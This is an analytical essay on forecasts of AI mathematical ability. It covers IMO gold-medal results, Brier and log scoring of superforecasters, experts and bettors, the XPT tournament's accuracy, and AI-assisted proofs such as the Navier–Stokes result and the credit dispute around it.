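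Other questions required a model that outsiders could use. On *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark made from newly held competitions, the released models scored below 40% on the 2025 olympiad, compared with 83% for the two unreleased ones. This suggests the answer is "no" to Manifold's question about a model published before the contest. However, a UCLA professor reported getting five solutions from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had already released, by writing a program that called the model repeatedly. The professor did not train the model further, but published the result only after the contest.

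The Independent reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek later released a gold-level model online for anyone to run or modify, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind had kept theirs closed. By then the 2025 problems had been public for months, so its result is weaker evidence than a score earned during the contest. The closed July systems didn't meet the conditions of either source named in the Polymarket contract, so someone who bet on the headline "AI wins gold" had misread the question.

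RedNote's perfect score in 2026 doesn't clearly settle the open-source question on Metaculus either. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported two days after the contest ended that RedNote planned to open-source the model "in the near future". But three weeks later RedNote released a different version, without the surrounding program.

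### The hardest problem

Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the "hardest problem" at 4%. He defined this as problem 6 unless it is geometry, or unless it is algebra and problem 3 is combinatorics. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, so neither exception applied. No AI solved it, and the forecast event didn't happen.

The table below gives the subjects and difficulty of each 2025 problem, from Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rated the problems on a scale that goes up in steps of five to 50, which he calls "brutal".

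| Problem | Subject | Rating | The AI proofs, in Epoch AI's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Pages of algebra replaced one spatial insight |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A long calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | The same direct route as people take |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | The same direct route as people take |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | The same direct route as people take |
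| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No correct answer |

Problem 6 asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 by 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column is uncovered. The obvious guess is 4,048. Far fewer tiles are enough, but finding the minimum is hard and proving it is harder. No language model found even the right number. OpenAI's model submitted no solution, and Alexander Wei of OpenAI said it "knew" it didn't have a correct one.

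The exceptions mattered in 2024, when they made problem 3 count instead of problem 6. If Christiano had named problem 6 every year, AlphaProof's solution to it would have counted as a success, except that it exceeded the time limit.

The gold forecast therefore came true and the hardest-problem forecast did not, even though Christiano's probabilities for them were only a factor of two apart. This fits Daniel Paleka's objection in 2022 that AI was much more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem. AI's perfect score in 2026 must have included the hardest problem, whichever it was, but that was one contest after the forecast's deadline.

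### How much the five solved problems showed

An AI winning gold was supposed to be evidence of mathematical ability beyond what AI had already shown. Epoch AI argued that the 2025 result gave little such evidence because the problems were unusually uneven in difficulty. An olympiad normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, five problems had ratings of 25 or lower, which had happened only once before since 2000, and the sixth was one of only three rated "brutal" in that period. A system of middling ability and one of much greater ability could both have scored 35 by solving the five easier problems.

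Earlier systems had solved problems at least as hard as the easier five. The hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. In May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of comparable difficulty. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use, solved problem 3 of the 2025 paper in one of four attempts. Each attempt took far more computing power than an ordinary answer, because the model wrote 32 drafts and chose one by judging a knockout tournament between them.

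Problem 3 looks intimidating but can be solved directly. It concerns functions *f* from positive whole numbers to positive whole numbers, where *f*(*a*) must divide *b*ᵃ − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*a*) for every *a* and *b*. The task is to find how large *f*(*n*) can be compared with *n*. Setting both *a* and *b* equal to *n* shows that *f*(*n*) divides *n*ⁿ. Trying prime numbers shows that, unless *f*(*n*) always equals *n*, every value of *f* is a power of 2. A further argument shows that *f*(*n*) is at most 4*n*, and an example reaches this limit. The AI proofs followed these steps with minor variations. Because the condition holds for all pairs of numbers, substituting values into it keeps producing useful information, and language models had been good at that kind of work for some time.

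The result was still surprising, even though the five problems were easy. Before the contest, Epoch AI had given AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, mostly through uninspired brute force. It had given language models a 60% chance of solving at least three problems, but only a 5% chance of either a creative solution or any solution to problem 3 or 6. A language model then solved problem 3. One can fairly object that this problem 3 was much easier than usual, since an outside expert rated it and Epoch AI had warned in advance that a medal's meaning would depend on the problems. But the type of system that won was still a surprise, because Epoch AI had expected gold from a specialised formal system and more modest progress from language models.

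The result also required reliability, as Epoch AI acknowledged. If an AI solves problems of this difficulty half the time and its successes are independent, it has about a 3% chance of solving five out of five with one submission each. To have an even chance, it needs to solve each problem about 87% of the time. The models also had to write proofs without logical gaps, and no computer program could check their ordinary-language proofs as Lean checks formal ones. The step from occasionally solving such problems to solving five in a row was therefore substantial, even if none of the five needed a new kind of reasoning.

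### A general model without tools

OpenAI considered its method the most important part of its result. Brown contrasted the model with earlier systems for games such as Go and poker, where researchers spent years building an AI that did little else. He said this was a general reasoning model that used new techniques for tasks whose results are hard to verify. It could spend hours reasoning, whereas OpenAI's o1 had spent seconds. If he is right, the gold medal is better evidence about AI in general than one from AlphaProof would have been.

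Sceptics replied that OpenAI had published no details of the training, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of it had focused on proofs. They also doubted that mathematics is a good example of a hard-to-verify task, because anyone can in principle translate a proof into a formal language and check it. Specialised systems had also already done well on olympiad problems, so a high score doesn't require general intelligence. Google DeepMind's model was a language model too, but the company had trained it on theorem proving and given it hints for the contest, which makes its score weaker evidence of general ability.

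In 2026, the general-purpose models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 42, within a year of the first gold. Claude Opus 5 was given only a request for a rigorous proof. All 24 of its solutions were accepted, so luck is also a poor explanation. OpenAI's claim that a general model could do this without special tools now looks correct, although OpenAI and Anthropic may still train their models heavily on mathematics.

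Epoch AI's objection about easy problems is also weaker for 2026. The median student scored one point on problem 2 and none on problems 3 and 6, so at least three problems were hard for people. They may not have been hard for AI in the same way. AlphaProof solved problem 6 of the 2024 paper, which almost no student managed, by repeatedly applying the given condition in a long case-by-case analysis. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide for markers resembles AlphaProof's. Either kind of proof can earn full marks, so finding out whether the 2026 systems were creative requires reading their proofs.

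## Scoring superforecasters, experts and bettors on the gold medal

An AI reached a gold-medal score in July 2025, so the probabilities people gave for that event can now be scored. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters gave a gold this early a 2.3% chance and domain experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Scoring formulas measure how far off each forecast was and how strongly the result favours one forecaster over another.

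### Brier scores, log scores and likelihood ratios

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. On the gold medal, the superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and the experts scored (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835.

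The log score uses only the probability *q* that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

Log score = −log₂ *q*

Scores are in bits, and lower is again better. A forecast of 50% scores one bit, 25% scores two, and each further halving adds one. The superforecasters scored 5.44 bits and the experts scored 3.54.

The likelihood ratio compares two forecasters directly:

Likelihood ratio = (probability A gave to what happened) ÷ (probability B gave to it)

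The ratio of the experts' probability to the superforecasters' is 0.086 ÷ 0.023, or about 3.7. Its base-2 logarithm, 1.9 bits, is the gap between their log scores. Under Bayes' rule, an observer who had trusted both groups equally would now give the experts 3.7 times as much weight as the superforecasters, if this question were the only evidence.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier and log scores by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *b* but states *p*, the expected Brier score is *b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *b*. The log score penalizes confident errors more heavily. If the superforecasters had said 0.1% instead of 2.3%, their Brier score would have risen only from 0.955 to 0.998, while their log score would have risen from 5.44 to almost 10 bits. A forecast of 0% would have had an infinite log score. The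 log score is therefore more useful for comparing people who all thought gold unlikely but disagreed about how unlikely.

| Forecaster | Date | Probability of gold | Brier score | Log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | 2.3% | 0.955 | 5.44 |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | 0.846 | 3.64 |
| XPT domain experts | October 2022 | 8.6% | 0.835 | 3.54 |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | 16% | 0.706 | 2.64 |
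| Manifold traders | February 2022 | 40% | 0.360 | 1.32 |
| Manifold traders | 12 July 2025 | 45% | 0.303 | 1.15 |

These rows cover slightly different events. XPT forecasters predicted the year in which an AI would win gold, so their figures come from probabilities spread over many years. The other rows come from yes-or-no questions about the contests up to 2025.

The Manifold traders did best, but a single trader had set the 2022 price, so that price is hard to call the judgement of a crowd. The market's score improved by only 0.17 bits over the next three years, because the price fell so far just before the contest. At the February 2025 price of 91%, the score would have been 0.14 bits.

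A bet at fixed odds only puts a limit on the bettor's score. azsantosk's even-odds bet on gold implies a log score below one bit, and Michael Vassar's bet against it implies a score above one bit. Christiano's other forecast, a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem, did well. AI didn't solve it, so the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0016 and a log score of 0.06 bits.

A bad score on one question can also be bad luck. If a forecaster's 2.3% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that such events happen 2.3% of the time, about one in 43 of them will still score 0.955. Over many questions the luck averages out. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports Brier scores of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters in earlier tournaments and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters. (Some tournaments use a version of the score that is twice as large.)

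### What one bit is worth

Yudkowsky gave gold a 16% probability and Christiano gave it 8%, so Yudkowsky gained log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit on Christiano when an AI won gold. If no AI had won by the deadline, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), or about 0.13 bits. By Yudkowsky's own estimate, he had only a 16% chance of winning the bet, so his expected gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. By Christiano's estimate, Christiano's expected gain was about 0.04 bits. They would have needed around twenty independent bets like this one before either could expect to be a full bit ahead.

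Christiano originally wrote that observers who had given the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight if Yudkowsky won, and Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's if Yudkowsky lost. The doubling again follows from Bayes' rule, with the likelihood ratio of 2 applied to even starting odds.

A betting market can give the same numbers. Suppose each man starts with 1,000 points and stakes the share that would make his points grow fastest in the long run, a rule called Kelly betting. The market price settles at 12%, halfway between their forecasts. Yudkowsky stakes about 45 points on gold and Christiano stakes about 333 against it. After a gold, Yudkowsky has 1,333 points and Christiano has 667, exactly two to one. Without a gold, Christiano has 1,045 and Yudkowsky has 955. Manifold co-founder Austin Chen did a rougher version of this calculation in the site's play currency.

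A commenter on Christiano's post thought the doubling was far too much. Because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the olympiad question, the commenter would have raised Yudkowsky's relative weight by only 5% after a gold, and Christiano's by 0.5% after a failure. The commenter also wanted the update to depend on the date, since a gold in 2022 would have favoured Yudkowsky more than one in 2025. Christiano largely agreed. He said the factor of two followed if each man was really a forecaster in a weighted mixture, but that neither had careful views and it would be reasonable not to update much. He moved the claim to a footnote and added there that the right update depends on how one assigns weights.

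The commenter's 5% is a very large discount. It is equivalent to the two men having said about 12.3% and 11.7%, which keeps only around 7% of the gap between them. Still, some discount makes sense. Christiano ended up at Metaculus's 8%, the same figure Yudkowsky had doubled, so the whole bit comes from Yudkowsky's judgement that the Metaculus forecasters were too low. That judgement was right, but it was a single decision that he spent little time on.

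Yudkowsky did not take up Christiano's invitation to publish a higher probability. If he had published 50%, he would have gained 2.6 bits on Christiano when AI won gold, but he would have lost 0.9 bits if it had not.

### How XPT produced its forecasts

XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, counted 89 superforecasters and 80 experts when it announced the first accuracy results in September 2025, but *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts typically worked at universities, research labs or think tanks on threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI, so "domain expert" does not always mean an expert on AI.

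Participants first made forecasts alone, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. They then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the participants debated again and submitted new individual forecasts. Most spent dozens of hours on this. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

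Paying people for accuracy doesn't work well when the question is whether humanity will survive until 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the organisers therefore also offered bonuses for written arguments that improved other participants' forecasts and for correctly predicting what other forecasters would say ("intersubjective accuracy"). Organisers can pay the second bonus immediately, but it rewards knowing the consensus even when the consensus is wrong.

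Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, despite incentives to share their best arguments. One participant later wrote that neither group had shown much knowledge of AI that was new to that participant. Another thought that most of those worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially.

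The institute combined individual forecasts by taking the median, the middle value when all the answers are in order. This stops a few extreme answers from dominating, but it also hides forecasters who were closer to the truth. If five forecasters say 1%, 2%, 2.3%, 10% and 30%, their median is 2.3% and their average is 9.1%, and the one who said 30% would have scored much better than the group. The superforecasters' 2.3% is also a median, so some of them may have given gold a far higher chance.

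### The 38 questions with answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Three of these were about how well AI would do on standard tests: MATH (school competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI achieved. The last column is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

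| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| IMO gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Superforecasters averaged 9.7% and experts 24.6%. Progress was faster than both groups expected, and the experts were closer on all four questions.

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The experts were further off on both questions.

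Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. For comparison, a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the 3rd percentile.

However, individual participants didn't beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm, but none that they beat the trend-extending one.

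This reflects the mix of questions more than it shows how to forecast AI. The no-change rule does well on questions such as whether a country will use a nuclear weapon by 2024. On the olympiad question, it predicts that AI will still not win gold, which is a worse forecast than the superforecasters' 2.3%. A good average over 38 such questions can therefore hide a poor record on the few where something changed quickly.

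### Whether experts beat superforecasters on AI

The four AI questions are weaker evidence for trusting experts over superforecasters on AI than they first appear. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65, or six bits, which looks overwhelming, but multiplication is valid only if the outcomes are independent, and they clearly aren't. Better language models raised the scores on all three tests and then won the gold medal, so a forecaster who underestimated language models in 2022 would have been wrong on all four questions for the same reason.

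The other extreme is that both groups thought an AI could win gold only if AI had also reached the three test scores. The probability of all four outcomes would then equal the probability of gold, and the combined likelihood ratio would be 3.7. The proper figure is probably between 3.7 and 65. Where it falls depends on how strongly each group thought the outcomes were linked, which separate forecasts on each question can't show.

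Choosing the thresholds after the fact also favours optimists. The figures for the three tests appear to be the probability of a score at least as high as the one AI reached. By that measure, someone who was certain that AI would score 100% on every test would look perfect despite overshooting. A forecaster whose median exactly matches the result gets 50%, so the experts' 43.5% on QuALITY means they were almost on target. Their large errors were on the other three questions. The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky avoids this problem because they fixed the event in advance.

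Four questions would be very few even without these difficulties. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) used 464 questions to compare AI models with human forecasters.

The climate results suggest another explanation for the experts' advantage on AI. The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. A general expectation of fast change would produce this pattern without any special insight into AI. That expectation would still have been more accurate for AI, but it isn't a reason to trust the experts' judgement of which AI developments will come quickly.

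Even on AI, the experts did better than the superforecasters but worse than someone answering 50% to all four questions, who would have had a total log loss of four bits. Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' answers had a total loss of 9.0 bits and the superforecasters' 15.0.

Other forecasting contests are better evidence than XPT's four questions, because they involved different people and periods. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, ran a contest on AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were best calibrated. AI experts' forecasts were also too low at first. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters were still underestimating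 progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same order over a later 18-month period. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders mostly overestimated it slightly.

Superforecasters have repeatedly predicted slower AI progress than experts have, and XPT fits that pattern. It is less clear that experts are reliable. In another of the institute's studies, most biosecurity experts said AI wouldn't cross one critical threshold until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. Knowing about AI may matter more than being an expert on the risk in question.

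Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of where each result fell within the crowd's probability distribution for Metaculus tournament questions on AI. The results were spread evenly enough that a statistical test found no overall bias. If the forecasts had been too cautious, the results should have clustered at the fast end.

Forecasting may also be easier over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers forecasts for the end of 2025 by 421 people, most of whom reported some experience in AI. Their median forecast for the top AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual top score was 40.7%. They were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and 7 points too high on a programming test. They did much worse on revenue, expecting three AI companies to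 reach a combined annualised total of $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. XPT's participants made their forecasts almost three years ahead, before ChatGPT was released, which partly explains their larger errors on AI.

Some people who work on AI safety now give almost no weight to superforecasters' views on AI. They argue that a track record justifies trust only in its own subject, and superforecasters built theirs mostly on geopolitics. Others reply that the effects of AI also depend on regulation and on how quickly people adopt it, and that no group has a proven record on all of this. The scores support a moderate version of the first view. They are a good reason to adjust superforecasters' forecasts of AI test results upwards, but they barely cover regulation or adoption.

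The group labels also hide differences within each group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in a later survey by the institute's expert panel, the top quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the hardest problems of a programming benchmark by 2030, far above the group's low median. The institute plans to check what its most accurate forecasters believe about other topics, which would be more useful than another comparison of group medians.

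### Accuracy and long-run views

XPT was partly meant to test whether people who forecast the next few years well have different views about the rest of the century. Its superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and its experts put it at 6%. They disagreed most about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four equal groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-run risk. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants' accuracy up to 2025 therefore gave almost no information about whether they thought AI was likely to cause a catastrophe.

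This result is weaker evidence against a relationship than it sounds. Accuracy over 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. If a quarter of the variation in scores reflected real skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.15. Most of the questions also weren't about AI, so the result doesn't show what the people who did best on the AI questions believed.

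Epoch AI's data allow a more direct check, because almost all the questions in its survey were about AI. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 with those who expected this later. The first group made higher forecasts on tests such as FrontierMath. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the second group's slight lead was not statistically significant. However, half the respondents expected such machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so the survey included few people with very long timelines.

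One XPT question asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for work on superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the experts will gain log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits, on the superforecasters, more than they gained from the olympiad. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will gain only about 0.12 bits. The answer depends on what Bostrom counts as AGI, so the score will partly measure how well each group predicted his judgement.

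## What AI systems have proved in research mathematics, and how it was checked

Unlike olympiads, open research problems have no set date, exam paper or official markers, so anyone judging a forecast about them has to find out what the AI proved, how much people helped and who checked the proof. In October 2025, a senior OpenAI employee publicly misstated what an AI had proved.

### Erdős problems, First Proof and the Jacobian conjecture

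The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, many of them in number theory and combinatorics. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that lists them and marks which are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems on the list. GPT-5 had found the solutions in already published papers. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on the site only means that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Finding existing solutions is useful to mathematicians, but it shouldn't count as evidence in forecasts about AI solving open problems.

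AI systems did solve some Erdős problems over the following months. Harmonic's Aristotle proved a version of problem 124 in Lean that turned out to be easier than the one Erdős probably had in mind. In January 2026, people using GPT-5.2 and Aristotle solved problem 728, a question about factorials, after users of Bloom's site had worked out what Erdős's ambiguous wording should mean. Lean confirmed that both proofs were correct, but it can't show how hard a problem was. The list includes problems that experts have failed to solve for decades as well as ones that may never have had a week of anyone's attention.

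The *First Proof* test of February 2026 took its ten questions from unpublished research, which avoided the problem of answers already being in the literature. Google DeepMind solved six and OpenAI about five. OpenAI had initially counted six, but lowered its count after experts found a flaw in one answer. For some questions, OpenAI staff had picked the best of several attempts.

Later in 2026, AI solved a harder problem by producing a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture of 1939. The conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Some of these rules can be undone by a rule of the same kind. For example, (*x*, *y*) → (*x*, *y* + *x*²) is undone by (*x*, *y*) → (*x*, *y* − *x*²). The Jacobian determinant, a quantity from calculus, measures how much a rule stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant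 is the same non-zero number everywhere, a rule of the same kind can always undo the original. A counterexample needs much less checking than a long proof, because a checker only has to compute the determinant, confirm that it is a non-zero constant, and show that two different inputs give the same output.

### Navier–Stokes and the outside force

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a team of AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous and ignoring its molecules. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, works against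 this. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, recalls in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that ten years ago nobody believed such a singularity existed.

The official problem has four versions, and a proof of any of them settles it. In versions A and B, a flow with no outside force stays smooth forever, either in infinite space or in a space that repeats itself. The agents proved versions C and D, in which a flow in the same two settings can break down. These two versions allow an outside force as long as it is smooth.

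Permission to add a force helps a great deal. The equations can be rearranged to give the force:

*f* = ∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* + ∇*p* − *ν*Δ*u*

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity and *f* the force. Anyone free to choose *f* can start with a flow that blows up and calculate the force that would produce it. But this force normally blows up too, which the rules forbid. The agents' solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches long and thin, speeding up as it shrinks. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the terms on the right-hand side become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

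The idea of using a force came from Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They built singular flows for related equations out of infinitely many layers, each with finer ripples than the last. Tao (2026) describes how the coarse layers amplify the fine ones exponentially, so that each layer takes over at the right time before the blow-up. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had constructed a singularity for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but the force was too rough to meet the Clay Institute's conditions.

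### Ten thousand agents

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and they set the model to work on all the unsolved ones. They ran many copies of it as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. Different groups received different versions of each problem, including all four versions of Navier–Stokes.

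The agents first solved one of the easier problems OpenAI had added. Nearly 100 of them took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations can develop a singularity without any outside force. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium Prize Problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra, an older model, needed another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

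People therefore chose the problem, wrote the prompts and decided where to focus, while the agents worked out the proof. Buckmaster, a mathematician working on the same questions, says OpenAI first described the work to him as typing in the problem and waiting, which would have involved far less human guidance.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (short chunks of text) for Navier–Stokes and 300 billion across all the problems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. Willison, a software developer, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million, which fits Bubeck's estimate, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

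The Lean proof is the main evidence that the result is correct. Three days after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and the prize process as deliberately unhurried. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize money.

### The credit dispute

The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist employed by Anthropic. They were working together privately rather than for their employers, and had used models from several companies, including OpenAI. They started from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method. Progress was slow for most of a year and then very fast, and by 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations with a smooth force can develop a singularity. They wanted to spend weeks rewriting the AI's text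 for human readers, but published early when they learned that OpenAI had heard about their work. Their papers, one of which Buckmaster described as "AI slop", appeared about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement.

Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to forcing only after hearing about the pair's work, according to Scientific American. Almost nobody else was using that approach, so he found it suspicious that OpenAI had reached it within days. OpenAI has denied the allegations. It says that it gave separate groups of agents all versions of the problem, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It also says that it accessed no specific user data, but accepts that its models may have improved partly by training on the pair's sessions, with identifying details removed.

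No public evidence settles this. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises a wider worry about whether researchers can safely use the labs' tools on unpublished discoveries. The two sides agree on some of the credit. OpenAI accepts that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first on the forced Euler problem. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

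The dispute affects how much the theorem shows about AI's ability to find a promising route without help, but not whether AI proved it. The agents had access to the literature, so they could have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers by themselves, but even then the most original idea would have come from humans.

Many mathematicians cared more about the case without a force, because then the fluid causes its own breakdown. Buckmaster and Alpöge settled that case in November, again with a lot of help from AI.

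| Equations | Outside force | People or company | Announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | Smooth | Alpöge and Buckmaster | 7 September |
| Euler | None | OpenAI | 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes | Smooth | OpenAI | 8 September |
| Euler | None | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu | 20 November |
| Navier–Stokes | None | Alpöge and Buckmaster | 20 November |

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all the November results came with Lean versions. The Navier–Stokes proof takes an expected path that relies on heavy computation. It numerically builds an approximate flow that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proves that an exact solution lies nearby. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, noted the next day that the pair had not yet released the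 key numerical calculation, so outsiders could not repeat every step.

### The release of 6 October

OpenAI published hundreds of results at once on 6 October, on the recommendation of an advisory group that includes the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, puts the number at 372, and Quanta Magazine at 377. Some but not all of the proofs came with Lean versions. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that, a day later, people seemed to have understood almost none of them.

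One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about networks in which every point needs one of a fixed set of colours, and each link has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find by trying each colour at one point and following the links until a choice leads to no contradiction. This method fails if even a few rules have to be broken. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to distinguish networks where 99% of the rules can hold from networks where only 1% can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

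This matters because many practical problems are too hard to solve exactly, so people settle for approximations. One such problem is to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An algorithm from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard, and it gives similar limits for a large family of other problems.

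Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, was one of the first to read the paper. In messages published by Aaronson, her husband, she described the central construction as "some alien craziness", a new kind of code unlike the ones experts had been trying. She also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI, because it cited earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results didn't rule out using it, and scattered related claims so widely that she asked GPT-6 Astra to put them together. These faults in the writing don't undermine the theorem, because the proof has a Lean version.

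Experts made much faster progress with another result from the same release, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann zeta function is a function of complex numbers that encodes the primes. Apart from some well-understood "trivial" zeros, all its zeros have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis says that this real part is always ½, which puts these zeros on a single line, the critical line. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model proved that none of them is more than ⅜ from that line. Before that, nobody had been able to exclude zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

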